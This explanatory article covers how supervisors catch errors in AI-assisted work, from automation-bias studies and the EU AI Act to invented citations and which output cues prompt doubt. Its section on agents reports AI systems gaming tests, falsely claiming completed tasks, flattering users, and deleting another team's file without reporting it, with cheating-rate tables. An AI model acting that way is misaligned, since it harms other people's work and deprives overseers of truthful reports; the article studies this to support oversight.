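# How Human Supervisors Detect Risk in AI-Assisted Work

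## What does someone overseeing AI-assisted work have to notice?

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the job of checking an AI system's output and the power to correct or reject it. Some of this happens in hospitals and courts, but much of it is ordinary office work, such as approving a report that someone else drafted with an AI model. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for the result. A reviewer is anyone who checks an AI output before it is used, and the supervisor is often the only reviewer. Psychologists began studying this kind of work with pilots and industrial plant operators long before current AI models existed, and some of today's vocabulary comes from that research.

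Suppose a team lead receives a four-page briefing at three o'clock, and it is due at five. A junior analyst used an AI model to draft it, and the team does not know the field. The briefing reads well. The sections come in a sensible order, most figures have a source beside them, and the recommendation follows from the argument. The lead has to decide whether to send it.

Some of the evidence for that decision is on the page. A total might not match the rows above it, or a striking claim might have no source. These are output cues, features of the output itself that may indicate an error. The lead also knows that the analyst is junior, that the field is new to the team and that two hours remain, none of which a reader could learn from the four pages. Each of these is a situational signal, a fact about how the work was made that changes the chance of an undetected error. If a specialist with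 a week to spare had produced the same text, the lead would have better grounds for sending it.

The word "undetected" matters in that definition because a deadline can raise the risk without causing the AI model to make more errors, by reducing the time someone has to find the errors in the draft. How much deadlines, unfamiliar tasks and inexperience each raise the risk is an empirical question.

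Supervisors need situational signals because some errors are not visible in the text. A confabulation, also called a hallucination, is plausible AI output that is false or that its source does not support. The analyst's draft might cite a survey of 1,200 firms that nobody carried out, in a sentence that reads just like the true ones around it. Or the survey might exist but not contain the figure the draft attributes to it, which is a confabulation even if the figure happens to be right. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people have difficulty telling accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as the systems become more advanced.

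Verification means checking an output against something independent of it. A supervisor can check that a survey cited in an AI-drafted briefing exists by opening the survey, or check a total by recalculating it from the original data. Rereading the briefing can't show whether the survey exists. Asking the same AI model whether its draft is correct hardly counts as verification, because the answer comes from the system whose reliability is in question.

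The last basic term is reliance, which means letting an output affect the decision or the finished work. Reliance comes in degrees, so a lead who rewrites every sentence of the briefing but keeps the figures has still relied on the figures.

### Doubting, checking and declining

Suspecting a problem, looking into it and rejecting the work are three different acts, and any one can occur without the others. A lead may find a market estimate suspiciously high, have no time to look it up, and send it anyway. Another may routinely open two cited sources in every briefing without suspecting anything. A third may have no particular doubts and check nothing, but cut a paragraph because the client does not accept AI-drafted text.

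The difference affects how to interpret the research. Asking people how much they trust an output measures doubt, counting how often they open the source measures checking, and only their final decision shows whether they relied on it. A warning label could therefore seem successful on a questionnaire because it makes people more suspicious, even if they still accept the same errors.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approach the same problem by asking what a person needs in order to reduce risk. They propose four conditions:

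- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, since the person must also want to avert the risk.

Noticing an error belongs under the second condition, and it does little good without the first. If the lead has no authority to miss the five o'clock deadline or cut a section, then "do not send it" is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to give the person influence. Even if the lead spotted every error in the briefing, the client would still receive them.

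### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking and judging for oneself. The term comes from 1990s aviation research by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. In *Automation Bias*, they were thinking of crews in airline-type "glass cockpits", where computers had taken over tasks such as planning routes and diagnosing faults. They wrote that people with this bias use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut that spares them the work of looking for themselves.

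The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated output. For example, the AI-drafted briefing states that a regulation took effect in March, and the lead sends it on even though the regulator's notice in the lead's own inbox gives the date as May. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the drafting tool highlights claims it cannot match to a source but fails to highlight a false one, and the lead misses it because they have been reading only the highlighted passages.

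In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong recommendations. Eighty students in a simplified flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it on an average of 3.92 of these occasions, and only one student never followed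 it.

The students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its reliability and had accurate instruments on the same screen. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Excessive trust therefore does not seem to explain their errors. They had general doubts about the aid, but those doubts did not lead them to check its instructions when it was wrong.

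The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented. We should not expect effects of the same size for a team lead with a briefing, because the students had to manage a joystick and had as little as ten seconds to react, whereas the lead has two hours and a text that doesn't change. Researchers have also measured catch rates, the shares of wrong outputs that reviewers flag, for AI output. Professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as the students made, and having a second person in the crew did not eliminate them.

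The difficulty may lie partly in the job itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers of process plants gave people a task they do badly when they automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the result. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

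Bainbridge's second point is that if a plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

The attention argument applies only loosely to the briefing because reading four pages is not like watching a dial. A lead who has approved thirty sound drafts in a row, though, may be closer to the plant operator's position. The point about competence applies much better. The team used an AI model partly because they did not know the field, and the lead, who does not know it either, now has to judge the draft. In-Mind's article gives a medical example: if an AI tool diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors 80%, how often will the doctors be able to tell which of the tool's diagnoses are wrong?

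"Impossible" is probably too strong for written work. Doctors and tools may fail on different cases, and checking a claim is often easier than producing it. The lead could not have written the briefing but can check in a few minutes whether a cited survey exists. Bainbridge's argument does imply, however, that a careful read by a non-specialist will not be enough.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Some of this is becoming law in the European Union. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay alert to a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the text calls "automation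 bias". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The article covers both doubting and declining more fully than checking individual outputs. It explicitly requires verification only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for policing and border control.

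None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and set these later dates, partly because technical standards were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

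The team lead's briefing would most likely fall outside the high-risk category. A weaker duty would still apply, because all organisations that provide or professionally use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure that literacy, not just support it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the most detailed study of the automation-bias clause, mainly criticises the Act for giving the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system, but automation bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, staffing and the working environment, all of which psychological research counts among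 the causes of the bias. In the briefing example, the software company could print a warning about over-reliance on every page, but it could not move the deadline or assign a more experienced analyst.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The page does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers too must address the bias as far as they control its causes, but the wording does not compel that interpretation.

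Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, satisfied by a paragraph in the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure that changes nothing should not count. But because automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, a provider anxious to comply might overcorrect and design a system that encourages people to reject sound outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

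Enforcement may be even harder. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, since a careful reviewer will sometimes miss an error too. There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The system fails a provider's test requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Yet the person overseeing it may judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who would examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. An approval ninety seconds after a four-page briefing arrived would be significant evidence of an inadequate review, however good the briefing was.

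## What do AI failures look like in finished work?

Whether a reviewer can find an error in ninety seconds depends on what kind of error it is. Work from stronger models still needs review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's own capability index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

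Several common failures go back to the way developers train and score language models, so it helps to start there.

### Why language models confabulate

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This teaches it that a citation contains surnames, a year, a title and a journal. It learns much less reliably which titles exist, because a false title can follow the same pattern as a real one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the resulting errors as ordinary classification errors. Where a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, it will produce some false ones.

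Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing the year of a survey correctly, guessing earns it 0.2 points on average instead of zero. A developer who optimises for the score therefore ends up with a model that guesses.

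A penalty for wrong answers would discourage the model from guessing when it is unsure. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, and more than 75% sure when it is three. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate the rankings are scored, because adding a hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in all the others.

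Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which creates a similar incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission that the model doesn't know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

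Researchers disagree about how much these failures can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a mathematical proof that every language model will confabulate on some possible input, and evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible because the proof covers all possible inputs, so a team lead can't use it to estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary office questions.

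### What the current rates measure

How much a model knows and how often it makes something up are separate measurements. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures both with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a confabulation rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

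This does not mean that 4.2% of the sentences in a briefing will be false, because a briefing contains summaries, inferences and citations as well as single facts. The rate also depends on which questions are counted. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 48 and gets two wrong, it has confabulated on 2% of all the questions but on 4% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

Requests for references have produced far worse results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations they generated. The older results are out of date. For example, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a finding of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, models that were superseded long ago.

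*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) is more useful to a supervisor because it shows when models invent references. It covers 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. When the prompt did not ask for citations, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal one, so every invented reference in the study followed a request to cite. A reference list therefore deserves more suspicion if the analyst's last instruction to the AI model was "add sources" than if the analyst gave the model documents to summarise. The rule probably has exceptions, and a researcher who counts fabricated references encountered one.

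### Invented sources, quotations and figures

Science offers the best evidence on invented sources in finished work because nearly every reference should match a database record. In *Fabricated Citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, drawn from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an American archive of medical research. HealthDay (2026) reports that the papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number of an article's record in the PubMed database. The team's automated system checked those and left out the other 23%. A language model helped separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles, and independent human reviewers checked the results.

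The system found 4,046 probable fabrications, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the share of papers affected rose steeply. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

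In the same interview, Topaz explained why fabricated references pass a first look. They have the correct format, the names of real, well-known researchers, a title that fits the paper's subject and a believable date. In the worst case the team found, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references they could check were fabricated. Their supposed authors were real experts in the field, and their dates clustered in 2023 and 2024. The audit began with a mistake of this kind. Topaz had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary and, knowing the risk, had checked all the references. A journal editor then questioned one of them, which the tool had made up and inserted.

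The letter does not show that AI caused the increase. Practical Neurology lists other explanations the researchers considered, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell ready-made papers. Topaz said the human check found that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but the check did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

It may have missed a great many. Zhao and colleagues used a different method on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where authors post papers before peer review. They searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, removed entries that were not academic works, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals. The share that failed was fairly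 stable until late 2022 and then rose, and Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. For PubMed Central the estimate is 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The most likely reason is that the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, and an article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues' method can't identify which individual references are fake, but it gives a better estimate of the scale. Their results also strengthen the case that AI is responsible, since fields and papers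 with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more non-existent references.

Existing checks removed only some of the hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations passed arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also found that when bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

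Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are less likely to catch a problem when so few references are invented. If one reference in 30 is invented, a lead who opens two at random has about a 7% chance of finding it. In the cancer paper, opening two at random would have turned up an invented reference about 85% of the time.

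Invented references differ statistically from real ones. *How LLMs Cite* found that they listed fewer authors, 1.81 on average, and that a program using only the text of the reference could rank a fake as more suspicious than a real one about 88% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller author teams, and names that were 22.2% less likely to belong to any known researcher. These differences can't establish whether a particular reference is fake, because many real papers have one or two authors.

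Opening the source is the check that works, because a search result or a real author's name is not enough. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the historian of science Sarah Richardson learned from a journal editor that a since-retracted paper had falsely cited Richardson and five other scholars. Some references mix true and false parts. In an editorial described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, at least nine of 31 references cited non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors.

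AI invents quotations and figures in the same way, by producing text that fits the pattern, and they can appear beside a correct reference. A reviewer can check a quotation by searching the source for a distinctive run of words. Checking a figure takes slightly longer, because the same number may appear in the source with a different unit, year or population.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

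Zhao and colleagues consider non-existent titles the easiest form of the problem to detect. They think that citing a real work for a claim it does not make is more common and harder to catch. People did this long before AI. Topaz mentions earlier reviews that found some kind of error in about a quarter of the references in medical papers.

An AI model can easily make this error when someone asks it to find support for an existing sentence. It looks for a work on the right subject, and *Hierarchical Memorization* notes that models favour highly cited papers even more than people do. For example, the model might cite a well-known report on remote work for the claim that remote teams lose 14% of their clients. The report is respectable and the link works, but the report doesn't mention clients.

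An error may not be visible in the finished work. A very specific claim attached to a very general source is a weak hint, as is a reference to a 200-page report without a page number. The reviewer has to look for the passage that supports the claim to expose the error. The quickest way is often to ask the analyst, who can usually point to the page if they have read the source.

### Lost qualifications and false premises

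A summary can mislead even if every statement in it comes from the source. Suppose an evaluation finds that new software cut processing costs by 12% in firms with more than 500 employees and made no difference in smaller ones. The AI-drafted briefing leaves out firm size and says only that the software "cut processing costs by 12%". An adviser relying on the briefing could recommend the software to a client with 80 employees, even though it made no difference in firms that small.

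Any summary has to leave things out, and the model may lack information about which details matter to this client. The raters' preference for confident answers probably also makes it more likely to drop qualifications, since they make a sentence sound less certain. The only sign of an omission is a result stated without its population, period or exceptions. The reviewer should start with the source's conclusions and limitations, ask which of them would change the decision, and check whether the summary includes them. Checking each sentence of the summary against the source will not reliably expose an omission, because each sentence has some support there.

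Some errors start with a false premise in the person's request. Suppose an analyst asks an AI model to explain why customer complaints rose in the spring, when they actually fell. The model could point this out, but it may instead supply three plausible reasons for a rise that never happened. *The System Hallucination Scale* traces such agreement to raters' preference for answers that match their own views. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. Its automatic classifier labelled 328 of them as sycophancy, where the system flattered or agreed with the user when it should not have. Nobody has verified these reports, and people post about bad experiences more than good ones, so the counts cannot show how often sycophancy occurs.

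The finished briefing presents the premise as background, often in a subordinate clause, and uses its evidence to support the explanation. Reviewers who check only the three reasons may find all of them plausible. It is better to check the complaint figures first and to read the analyst's original request, which will show whether the model reached the conclusion itself or was given it. Asking the question again in neutral terms ("how did complaints change in the spring?") can also help, but the answer still needs checking against the data.

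### Work by agents: steps not done and tests passed by cheating

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its finished work often includes an account of what it did, for example that it compared every figure with the annual report or that all the tests passed. The agent generates these statements too, and they can be false. Agents can also cheat on a test by passing it without doing what it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a programming agent might write code that returns the right answers only for the cases in the test.

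The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The figures below come from Gray Swan and Faisal.

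| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so a supervisor should know which model did the work.

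A low score in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Impossible tasks also raise the rate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for unsolvable coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

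Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the institute considers its estimates a lower bound. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated at least once and that most did not admit it when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

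Sometimes the rule is unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra play chess in what the instructions called a test of its ability. In all 20 runs, it used a chess program and did not mention this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent cheating comes from an ambiguous request. The missing disclosure matters either way, because someone who read only the final output would have credited the model with the wins.

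An AI failure in finished work therefore usually looks like a clean report. To check the report, a supervisor needs evidence that the agent did not write or could not change. For code, that means running tests the agent has never seen and checking whether it edited the existing ones. For a briefing, the supervisor can use the system's automatic log of actions to see whether the agent opened the annual report it says it checked. Careful inspection can still miss cheating, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. For research, Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

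### Does training select for errors that reviewers miss?

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine the plan to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to make more powerful AI safe. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, errors that raters notice lower the model's reward and become rarer, while errors they overlook go unpenalised. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch, which would affect all of the patterns described above.

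Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and its reviewer catches only the obvious ones. If training then removes 90% of the obvious errors, the model makes only 28 errors in total, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 29%. The same 20 subtle errors still get through, and the work now looks much more reliable.

Second, they claim that AI systems make "alien mistakes", errors unlike those a person would make, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues is a poor guide. In their example, an agent builds a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that.

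The reference studies give the second claim some direct support. Topaz describes the older, human errors as wrong page numbers or misreported findings in references to real articles. Checks designed for those errors miss a well-formatted reference to an article that never existed. The evidence for the first claim supports its premises better than its conclusion. Raters favour confident and agreeable answers, and current models oversell incomplete work. Testing whether approval training makes the remaining errors harder to catch would require comparing reviewers' catch rates on a model's work before and after the training. Bowkis and colleagues offer the claim as a reason to expect trouble, and they concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

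If raters open every cited source, invented sources lose reward and the selection helps the supervisor. The argument is therefore weaker for references than for matters of judgement, such as whether the evidence in a briefing justifies its recommendation.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be more alike than human ones, because copies of a model share the same training. That would make a second opinion from the same model worth little. Different models can still usefully check each other, at least for references. In *How LLMs Cite*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations on which three or more models agreed.

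## Which features of an output prompt people to doubt it?

If training leaves behind the errors that people overlook, it helps to know what they notice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of people using AI systems and describe two kinds of scepticism. In output-based scepticism, something in the output itself prompts doubt, such as a total that does not match its rows. In category-based scepticism, the reader knows that a type of content, such as a figure, a citation or a policy term, is often wrong or would be harmful if wrong. For example, a team lead might open every survey cited in an AI-drafted briefing, even if each citation looks fine, because AI models sometimes invent surveys.

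Category-based scepticism matters most for well-made confabulations, such as the invented references described earlier, because they show no visible sign of being false. But it applies equally to all 30 references in a list, so the lead knows to check the list without knowing which reference is false.

Researchers have mostly studied the output-based route. Blanchard and colleagues class the cue as output-based in 14 of the 18 studies and category-based in three. None varied the type of content. A study that uses only medical questions cannot show whether people examine medical claims more closely than others. To find out, researchers would have to plant equally subtle errors in, say, figures and general descriptions, and see which errors the same readers question.

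All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two scepticism. So in most of them, the researchers infer doubt from a change in what people accept, although people can reject an answer without doubting it.

A cue is useful to a supervisor if people react to it and it is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones. Experiments are good at testing the reaction but much worse at testing whether the cue is linked to real errors, because researchers usually decide which answers will cite a source or express uncertainty.

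### Implausible claims and conflicts with prior knowledge

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested several cues in one quiz experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each. Every question came with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Its responses included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and Kim and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

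When Theta gave a bare answer, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. The wrong answers seemed more plausible. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of difficult questions, so the result can't be generalized to all AI output. But it shows how a sense of plausibility can mislead. A lead who shares a common misconception about a market will doubt a correct briefing and trust one that repeats the misconception.

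Conflict with prior knowledge is only as reliable a cue as that knowledge. For experts it may be the best cue available, because a specialist who knows that a regulation took effect in May will question a sentence that says March.

Agreeing with a conclusion can also make people less likely to notice flaws in the reasoning behind it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people judged flawed AI reasoning. Trust in the model increased with agreement with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and people who trusted it more detected fewer errors (−0.45). These correlations do not show which came first. People who already agree may read less carefully, or people who spot the flaw may stop agreeing. Participants rarely noticed missing steps, possibly because readers fill in obvious steps without realising it.

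### Contradictions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations were contradictory (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways too. People still agreed with most of the contradictory responses, although each was under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge.

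Contradictions were also a sign of error in this small set, since none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one. The absence of contradictions was much less informative. Nine of the 21 consistent explanations (43%) supported wrong answers, which is only slightly below the 50% error rate of the whole set. A supervisor who finds a contradiction in a briefing therefore has a strong reason to stop, but finding none is very little reason to trust it.

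A model can also contradict its earlier responses. Before the quiz experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked about the individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. But when participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, though a model can repeat an error just as consistently.

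### Sources

The table shows how often participants in the quiz experiment gave the same final answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding sources without an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered their agreement with wrong ones. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, as a typical AI-drafted briefing does, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%, almost the level for answers with neither.

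The best format depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If only one in ten of Theta's answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and about 69% of the time with sources alone. When most answers are correct, the extra right answers that people accept with explanations outnumber the extra errors, though the supervisor is still responsible for those errors.

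The benefit came partly from reading the sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still got the answer wrong, even though all the sources were real and relevant and most of their information seemed accurate.

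Citations can make people doubt an answer less, even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants were shown random citations, which were unrelated web pages the system had found for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

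Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). Ding and colleagues found lower trust in the answers that people checked, and they interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have caused the distrust. The study shows that citations reassure people, but it did not measure whether people accepted false answers as a result.

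People react to missing sources. In the quiz experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. The experiment can't show whether outputs without sources are more likely to be wrong, because the researchers had added or removed the sources themselves. An analyst can also remove this cue very easily by asking the AI model to add sources, and as we saw, such requests can produce invented references.

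### Explanations

The table suggests that explanations mostly make answers more acceptable, including wrong ones, even though an explanation could expose an error by showing the reasoning that led to it. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources and explanations have different effects because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Participants' desire to ask follow-up questions fits this account. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation.

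Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model, but there is no obvious reason why readers would respond differently to length now.

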